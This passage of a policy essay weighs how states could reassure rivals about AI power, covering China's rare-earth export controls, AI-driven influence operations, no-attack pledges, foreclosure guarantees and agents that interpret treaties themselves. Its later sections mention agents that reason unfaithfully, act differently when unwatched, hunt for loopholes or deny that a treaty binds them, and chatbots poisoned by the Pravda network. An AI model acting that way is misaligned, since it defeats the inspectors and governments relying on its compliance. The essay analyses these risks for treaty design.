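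| October 30, 2025 | The two presidents agree to a one-year truce near Busan, South Korea |
| November 2026 | China extends its pause on the October rules by two months, to January 10, 2027 |

The April controls quickly disrupted production. Some manufacturers held only about a week's stock of magnets, Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan, and Indian carmakers cut output. The October rules could have done much more damage. China would have refused most licenses for military users, and an American company might have needed Chinese approval to send an American-made processor to an American laboratory. Washington responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff.

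The United States made two main concessions at Busan, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. It halved a 20% tariff related to fentanyl, and it suspended for a year its new Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on its blacklist. Evenett puts the number of affected Chinese companies in the thousands. In return, China suspended the October rules and agreed to issue general licenses. Lowenkron (2025) reported in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* that, according to the White House, China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip firms. China kept the April licensing system and, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, its ban on exporting dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to the American military.

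Within three weeks of announcing the October rules, China had changed the policy of the world's strongest military power. This is evidence that control of supplies can work without force behind it, as in the formal example where a ban on attack leaves the rival's other routes open. But the American government gave up only one new rule and half of one tariff, and it would presumably have resisted a demand to change its alliances or its government much longer. It was also using its own control over supplies, since China depends on foreign chip technology. A small neighbor with nothing to withhold might have had to concede more.

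Companies stockpiled, and carmakers doubled or tripled their orders from a German magnet maker. European officials reported that China approved half of license applications in October 2025 and about three-quarters by December. Building new mines and refineries takes much longer than stockpiling, and the October rules also restricted the export of refining and magnet-making technology, which would have made independence more expensive. The European Parliament research note *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) described the weaknesses in European supply chains as hard to mitigate.

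Evenett compared China's exports in the six months after the truce with the same months of the previous four years. China shipped 33.2 million kilograms of magnets, about a quarter more than average. Only the United States received fewer magnets than in any of the four years, 9% below its average. It also received no yttrium metal. Magnet shipments to the European Union were 36% above average, and Japan's were 50% above. Evenett sees a hint of "divide and rule" in this and suggests that the European Union could lose its favorable treatment if it restricted Chinese imports. If that is right, China gains influence over countries it has never cut off.

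The truce left China's leverage in place. In May 2026 Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, told S&P Global (2026) that the wording of an American fact sheet suggested China would keep its licensing system. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported that China had extended its pause on the October rules. The two governments were still negotiating a lasting deal at the time. Two weeks later China paused its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for another two months. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that Washington had meanwhile announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. Each short extension gives Beijing another chance to bargain, but it also gives buyers another reason to look for other suppliers.

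On this evidence, controlling supplies has achieved more than AI persuasion, since none of the exposed persuasion operations demonstrably changed a government's policy. Supply control is also easier to see, because a threat to withhold magnets works only if the other side knows about it. But the dependence builds up quietly through years of ordinary purchases, and by the time a government receives the threat, its quickest remedies may be gone. A target of persuasion has more time to respond, since platforms can remove accounts and opinions drift back, but it may never learn that the persuasion happened.

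### AI services as a hub

Evidence about dependence on foreign AI is thinner, and some of the best of it comes from the companies' own reports on misuse. The Chinese official who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports gave an American company, OpenAI, a detailed account of a secret program, which it published. The Iranian propagandists told Claude their locations, institutions and roles, which helped Anthropic identify them. Anthropic says it shares intelligence from such cases with the authorities where appropriate. These are small-scale examples of the panopticon effect, and they required no intrusion because the users typed in the information themselves.

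The companies also closed the accounts, an example of the chokepoint effect, but this worked less well. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the Iranians got in with foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location. The Chinese program could fall back on domestic models. A few propagandists can manage with disguised accounts, but a country's hospitals, banks and ministries could not. If those institutions came to depend on a rival's AI, the rival could threaten to withdraw it, much as China threatened to withhold magnets. These cases involve a handful of users, so they show how such leverage would work but provide little evidence of how strong it would be.

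A supplier could also influence what its users think. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute have equal access to the best AI, its makers can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A state whose companies supplied its neighbor's favorite chatbot would already have an audience there, without needing fake accounts. The no-attack pledge would forbid its AI from breaking into the neighbor's ministries, but the AI could still favor certain positions when answering the ministries' daily questions.

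### Rules that spare ordinary speech and trade

If the two governments added to the pledge a rule that the rival's AI must never influence the neighbor's politics, the AI could not translate a news broadcast, draft a diplomat's speech or answer a student's question about tariffs. Conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift people's political views, so an AI could break the rule without trying to persuade anyone.

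A rule against false claims would be narrower, but it would still allow most of the persuasion in the trials. Some of the AI models made accurate claims more consistently than the human persuaders did. A rival could persuade people with carefully selected true statements.

A rule against concealing who is speaking seems more practical. It would forbid the fake accounts in the Chinese and Malaysian operations but leave diplomats and openly labeled state broadcasters alone. Enforcing it would still be difficult because a covert post may be identical to one a citizen would write, so an inspector would have to establish authorship each time. For example, OpenAI exposed an operation linked to China that amplified Americans' existing worries about data centers and energy prices. The rule would also have to cover AI that the rival doesn't own. The Iranian officials used an American model, so a pledge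 that bound only Iran's own AI would not have covered them.

Rules about supplies raise questions of motive. China cited national security for its rare-earth controls, and the United States gives the same reason for restricting chips. Exporting countries also refuse licenses for many legitimate reasons. If an AI advised the licensing office, inspectors would have to judge whether each refusal it recommended was a precaution or an attempt to coerce.

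A numerical rule would avoid arguments about motive. Suppose China had promised never to let its exports of each rare-earth product to each partner fall below the lowest level of the previous four years. Evenett's figures for November 2025 to April 2026 show how that promise would have applied.

| Destination | Products below the four-year range | Magnets compared with the four-year average |
| --- | --- | --- |
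| United States | Yttrium, mixed metals, other rare-earth metals, magnets | 9% lower |
| Japan | Mixed metals | 50% higher |
| South Korea | Other rare-earth metals | 29% higher |
| United Kingdom | Terbium | 4% lower |
| European Union | None | 36% higher |
| ASEAN | None | 22% higher |

The rule would have flagged the American shortfall, which Evenett thinks may be delayed punishment. It would also have flagged Japan, South Korea and Britain, where the data give little reason to suspect a cutoff. The British breach would have been 10 kilograms of terbium, and the South Korean breach about 200 kilograms of metal. Trade in these metals is irregular, and shipments depend on what buyers want, on smuggling and on how exporters label their goods. A looser threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would let a government gradually cut supplies to its neighbor.

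The numerical rule would also have missed China's most effective move. The October controls won concessions before they took effect, and so before they had reduced any shipments. Negotiators could forbid the threat itself, but it looks much like the advance notice governments normally give so that companies can prepare for new export rules.

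## Analyses of broader commitments and what each leaves open

The narrow rules on speech and supplies did not cover important moves by the rival, and some also prohibited harmless ones. Some policy researchers instead start from what a state fears most, losing its independence, and ask whether a rival could credibly promise not to cause that by any means.

### A promise not to threaten another state's survival

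Patell and Guest study a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States decides not to threaten the existence of its adversaries even if its AI would make that easy. They call the renounced act "trampling", which means using a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival. The promise covers every method, so a new weapon, a cyberattack or an influence campaign would break it if it threatened an adversary's survival.

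The case for restraint rests on American self-interest. An adversary that expects to lose its sovereignty may start a war while it still can, and that war would badly harm the United States even if the United States won. Washington reasoned similarly at some points in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some ability to win a nuclear war.

Because promising restraint in a speech is easy, Patell and Guest look for actions that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. They call these foreclosure guarantees. A capability guarantee means American AI cannot do certain things, such as design a decisive new weapon. A propensity guarantee means the AI could do them but refuses, even when its operator asks. The no-attack pledge is a propensity guarantee that covers only attacks.

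A capability guarantee would be safer if the AI turned out to be misaligned, because an AI that can't design such a weapon can't cause that harm, whatever its goals. It would also take more work, because developers would have to find and suppress dangerous abilities that may emerge as a by-product of general ability.

Patell and Guest describe four obstacles to foreclosure guarantees, one of which is the difficulty of steering an AI's behavior. Users often get AI systems to do things that developers trained them to refuse, so even a government acting in good faith would struggle to build an AI that knows how to trample but never does.

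Verification is also unresolved. Besides checking known systems and ruling out hidden ones, inspectors would need evidence that nobody had altered a model since they examined it, because anyone who holds its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

Dual-use inventions are the obstacle closest to substitution. An AI that refuses to help trample anyone could still discover a new material or sensor, which people could then use against an adversary without any AI. A guarantee that prevented this would have to restrict the AI's science, and might rule out too much useful research to be practical because so much of it also has military uses. The word "assist" creates the same problem for the no-attack pledge. If it covers every invention that later improves a weapon, an AI could hardly work on batteries, but if it covers only direct help, the army can still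 use the AI's inventions.

The remaining obstacle is that AI systems help to build their successors. Each system would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the guarantee, which is also the purpose of Delaney's second rule. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely difficult. They also consider it dangerous, because it would deliberately suppress developers' ability to change an AI's goals, which they need to correct their mistakes. A government could use the same technique to lock in malicious principles.

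Even a perfect guarantee of restraint would not limit a state's growth. Patell and Guest point out that a United States that trampled its rivals would lose its reputation, and they present as the attractive alternative a future in which it "simply uses powerful AI to outgrow and out-innovate its adversaries". A rival might not find that future very reassuring. Delaney counts China as near-totally disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or if China stops being a great power. Restraint addresses the first outcome, but the second could result from American growth alone.

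### Sovereignty in a model's specification

In the United Nations Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China, the United States promised to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest suggest that developers write this principle into their model specifications and train their models to follow it. They think this would give other governments some evidence of American intentions, even if officials could easily get around the principle. The government could make that somewhat harder with a public procedure for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes the principle, and tight limits on who may use a model without it. A much more ambitious version would guarantee that every American AI refuses to violate sovereignty, but it would face all four obstacles.

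At least one developer already has a related rule. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as published in January 2026, lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions. One is helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Like a sovereignty clause, this rule covers economic means as well as force.

The two rules would apply to different cases, though. Anthropic's rule depends on whether the power is legitimate, which the constitution ties to fair process, accountability and openness. An elected government that lawfully bought up its neighbor's power companies might pass that test, but a sovereignty clause would make Claude consider how the purchases affected the neighbor. Control over one small country's grid would probably also be less than the extreme control Anthropic had in mind. The constitution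 covers Claude's general-access models, and Anthropic can revise it at any time, so a foreign government could not treat it as a promise about American military AI.

A sovereignty clause is weak against economic pressure because lawyers disagree about how much of it a state may apply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice did not regard the American trade embargo on Nicaragua, or cuts in aid and sugar imports, as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. An AI that learned what "sovereignty" means from international law could reasonably conclude that withholding magnets from a neighbor, or threatening to, does not violate the neighbor's sovereignty.

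### Agents that interpret the treaty they follow

If a rule contains a vague word, someone has to interpret it each time it matters. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that the AI agents do this themselves before they act. One version of their proposal works as follows:

1. The agent checks whether its goal, or a step toward it, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible readings.
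3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty accepts.
5. It then goes ahead, or refuses and considers another course.

The agents would interpret the text as states are supposed to, under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention. The article calls for reading a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its object and purpose. Courts also apply a principle of effectiveness. If a provision has two possible readings and only one lets the treaty have its intended effect, they choose that one. The United States never ratified the convention, but the State Department has said that the convention codifies existing law.

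This would close some loopholes. If a treaty meant to protect civilian supplies covered "ports and power stations that serve the armed forces", an agent that applied Article 31 could no longer treat civilian ports as unprotected. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a bare list of constraints invites agents to work around it, so they want treaties to state their aims clearly and fully. Agents can consult very long documents, so negotiators could also write rules for individual military bases or undersea cables. They could also test a draft for likely exploits and close them in advance.

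Treaty-following agents would also make it harder for a government to violate a treaty and deny responsibility. If a loyal but lawless agent violates a treaty on its own initiative, other governments can't tell whether officials ordered it. Experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite found that people who delegate tasks to AI often induce it to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. An agent that refuses to breach the treaty would protect the other party whether officials ordered a breach or only encouraged one indirectly.

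However, an agent can use a treaty's purpose only to choose among meanings that its words allow. "Attack" does not ordinarily mean buying a power company. An agent that interpreted the no-attack pledge perfectly would therefore approve the purchase, even if the preamble gave the treaty's purpose as preserving each party's independence. The last step of the procedure could even speed up substitution. An agent whose government wants to dominate the neighbor would reject a cyberattack and then look for another plan that passes the check, which is the search Yudkowsky describes.

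The agents might also act like a foreign ministry's lawyer, looking for a defensible reading of the treaty that favors their own state rather than the reading a neutral judge would think best. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests when several readings are defensible. Training that rewards an AI for pleasing its users could also encourage this bias. The experiments on AI models suggest that recognizing a rule's purpose doesn't ensure that a model will follow it.

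Inspectors could read the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its conclusion. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of obligation. The models correctly described the method for identifying such rules, but further questioning showed that they had instead run a general search that included unsuitable sources, such as reports by nonprofit organizations. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could test the agents until both sides accept the agents' conclusions, however the agents reach them. But the agents might behave differently when nobody is watching.

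Article 31 requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty in practice, so a government could also publish false records of that practice for AI systems to find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has produced up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims at least a third of the time. Maas and Olasunkanmi would restrict the agents to authenticated records.

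An agent might argue that treaties bind states, and that it is neither a state nor a state official, so the treaty doesn't apply to it. The parties could prevent this with a clause naming the agents the treaty covers.

A treaty could also set up a tribunal to interpret its provisions. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the tribunal rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that agents have precedents before a real case arises. Under the no-attack pledge, it might consider whether a threat to cut off a hospital's software amounts to an attack. The parties could withdraw from the treaty if the tribunal strayed too far from their intentions, so it probably couldn't interpret a ban on attacks as a ban on dominance.

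The proposal mainly concerns agents that states deploy. If a private company uses its own AI to buy a neighbor's suppliers, the treaty covers that AI only if its terms require governments to regulate their companies. The treaty doesn't cover human buyers. Maas and Olasunkanmi also consider today's agents too unreliable for this role, and intend their proposal for more capable agents that they expect in the near to medium term.

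### The no-attack pledge in three wordings

The same aim can produce quite different rules. Negotiators could write the no-attack pledge in three ways:

- A list of banned acts: no AI of either party will carry out or assist an armed attack on the other, or an intrusion into its networks.
- A ban by purpose: no AI of either party will carry out or assist any act meant to bring the other under foreign control, whatever the means.
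- A list of permitted acts: in its dealings with the other party, an AI may sell listed goods, translate and answer questions. It may do nothing else until a joint commission approves.

The table applies each wording to seven things a rival might do.

| The rival's AI | List of banned acts | Ban by purpose | List of permitted acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| breaks into the control system of the neighbor's grid | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
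| disables the grid by a new method that is neither an armed attack nor an intrusion | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| buys the grid through front companies | allowed | forbidden if inspectors can show the aim | forbidden unless the list includes investment |
| runs fake accounts in the neighbor's election | allowed | forbidden if inspectors can show the aim | forbidden |
| sells the neighbor listed medicines until it depends on them | allowed | forbidden if inspectors can show the aim | allowed |
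| makes its own economy far larger than the neighbor's | allowed | allowed if the aim is prosperity | allowed |
| offers the neighbor a useful new service | allowed | allowed | forbidden until the commission approves |

None of the wordings reliably stops the rival from outgrowing its neighbor. A limit on computing power or capability might, but it would require a different treaty.

The parties give up the least under the list of banned acts, and inspectors can check compliance without asking about motives. Its weakness is that definitions become outdated. Patell and Guest cite an American bill from 2014 that would have required the president to consult Congress about any "significant armed conflict". The bill defined this as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI-designed weapons might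 involve no soldiers and finish within hours, so it could fall outside the definition on both counts.

A ban defined by purpose covers new methods as soon as they are invented, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon does. But inspectors would need evidence of what the rival's officials or AI intended, and states would choose a narrow pledge largely because they can't check that. The ban also requires an AI to judge the aims of the people giving it orders, and officials who wanted control of a neighbor's power grid could mislead it by saying that buying the grid was a good investment.

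The list of permitted acts has the drawbacks of any such list for a general-purpose AI. Inspectors would have to see all of the AI's dealings with the neighbor, including commercial ones, and the commission would delay many harmless products.

These drawbacks shrink sharply if the list covers only weapons. Patell and Guest discuss active shields, a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler for weapons that can fire only after the other side attacks. But the weapon needs some way to determine that an attack has happened. The owner has a reason to fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the adversary has a reason to hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side might also push for criteria that it secretly knows how to fool.

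A simpler limit would be easier to agree on. A missile could disable itself when it enters the adversary's airspace, so its computer would only have to work out the missile's location. This limit would do less than a ban on first strikes, but the missile would probably be harder to deceive. The shields or geofenced weapons would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was building replacements without the limits.

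Different wordings therefore suit different systems. Negotiators could list permitted acts for weapons and banned acts for general-purpose AI, and state the purpose in the preamble to settle doubtful cases. This would make attacks harder than any single wording, but would still allow purchases and growth.

### Whether nuclear weapons limit the worst outcome

The case for accepting an incomplete bound is that a state may not need protection against everything. Such a bound might be enough if the rival cannot conquer the state, and the state can respond to slower threats and feels safe enough not to start a war.

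Nuclear weapons may already provide the first of these. To dominate a nuclear-armed country, a leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to below a disastrous level. Patell and Guest say this requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and they cite Coates, who thinks an AI monopoly is unlikely to meet them. Two Carnegie Endowment researchers reach a similar conclusion in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, but they consider it only probable.

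The opposite view is that a sufficiently capable AI could find and destroy the other side's weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes fast autonomous weapons that could knock out command centers and launchers, and AI-based intelligence that could locate submarines. A LawAI commentary discusses the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could find and destroy weapons with sensors and billions of tiny drones. It leaves open whether he is right and suggests that nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

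The political scientist James Fearon contributed an essay on the question to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or build perfect missile defenses, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. The same paper warns that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

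*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on this. In its simple model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal, D is the damage from nuclear war if it doesn't, and I is the initial cost. With invented values of 10 for I and 1,000 for D, the prize must be worth 9,100 if the strike has a 10% chance of success, 1,020 if the chance is 50%, and about 122 if it is 90%. An AI that raised the chance of success would therefore make an attack more tempting. The paper goes further and assumes that the first country to control AGI could dominate the other completely, with no credible retaliation, an assumption Fearon and Coates reject.

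If deterrence holds, it mainly blocks conquest, the same route the no-attack pledge blocks. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over the purchase of a port. But a nuclear-armed neighbor can refuse an ultimatum or nationalize the port without fearing invasion, so the slower routes can no longer be backed by force. Countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally lack this protection, so the pledge matters more to them.

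The pledge could also help preserve deterrence. If the parties agreed that tracking the other's submarines and mobile launchers counts as assisting an attack, neither could use AI to prepare a first strike under cover of intelligence gathering.

### How much reassurance prevents a war

Patell and Guest set a lower standard than full security. They want the adversary to be confident enough that it doesn't start a preventive war. In their model, war costs the adversary c and trampling would cost it V_B, which is larger. Suppose that a currently restrained government has a probability p of becoming aggressive by the time it gains a decisive advantage. The adversary then stays at peace as long as

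p ≤ c / V_B.

If the adversary would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it tolerates up to a 20% chance of betrayal. If it also thinks the rival has only a 30% chance of ever gaining the advantage needed to trample it, that limit rises to 67%. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint becomes much more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

Their model assumes that the adversary loses nothing if the rival keeps its promise, but substitution means it still can. Suppose the rival honors the pledge but uses growth and purchases that leave the neighbor 15 worse off. The neighbor then stays at peace only if its expected loss from peace, 100p + 15(1 − p), is no more than the 20 it would lose in a war.

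| What the neighbor expects | Highest chance of betrayal it will accept |
| --- | --- |
| The rival is certain to gain the advantage, and a kept promise costs the neighbor nothing | 20% |
| The rival has a 30% chance of gaining the advantage, and a kept promise costs nothing | 67% |
| The rival is certain to gain the advantage, and permitted means cost the neighbor 15 | 6% |
| The same, but nuclear deterrence limits the loss from betrayal to 40 | 20% |

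If the neighbor would lose more than 20 from the rival's use of permitted means, the neighbor would prefer war even if it were certain that the rival would never attack. So the quality of the rival's substitutes matters even for a pledge meant only to prevent war. The numbers are invented, and real governments don't calculate this way, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the numbers.

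Uncertainty may also be less helpful than this model suggests. In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, because it raises the risk of miscalculation. A government that doesn't know how far ahead its rival is could overestimate the threat as easily as underestimate it.

### When the rival's power or its government changes

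Penalties that deter a government today may look trivial after AI has made its country far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. In their model, an aggressive government keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the prize. If dominance is worth 100 and the reputation and trade it would lose are worth 30, the government breaks its promise.

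An effective bound on the worst outcome helps here because it reduces the value of breaking the promise. If nuclear deterrence and the neighbor's own precautions cut that value to 25, a penalty of 30 is enough. The government could also raise the penalty. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States trampled anyone. But a much richer United States might not mind losing the chips, or might take them back by force.

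The neighbor also wouldn't learn much from its rival's agreement to the pledge. An aggressive government has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, because it expects to dominate later. It would therefore accept any up-front sacrifice that a restrained government would.

The power shift also weakens the argument that the neighbor can respond to slower routes, because its peaceful options become less effective as the leader pulls ahead. Patell and Guest note that other states punish a country by changing how they deal with it later, and a state far enough ahead might not care. So the pledge gives the neighbor time, but the neighbor has to use it early. If the neighbor expects to catch up within a few years, or expects the leader's advantage to fade, the pledge only has to last until then.

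The type shift problem is that the rival's intentions can change. Suppose a restrained government has a 3% chance each year of giving way to an aggressive one. The accumulated chance is 14% after five years and passes the 20% limit in the eighth. By then a neighbor that was right to trust the pledge when it signed would prefer war to waiting, even though its rival had done nothing wrong. If the neighbor also loses 15 to permitted means, the limit is 6%, and the accumulated chance reaches it in the third year.

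Building the pledge into the AI could help, because inspectors might notice a new government removing it. The neighbor could then stay at peace for as long as the inspectors found nothing, without having to trust every future government. But if the rival has spent those years growing and buying suppliers, the neighbor may be less able to defend itself when the warning comes.
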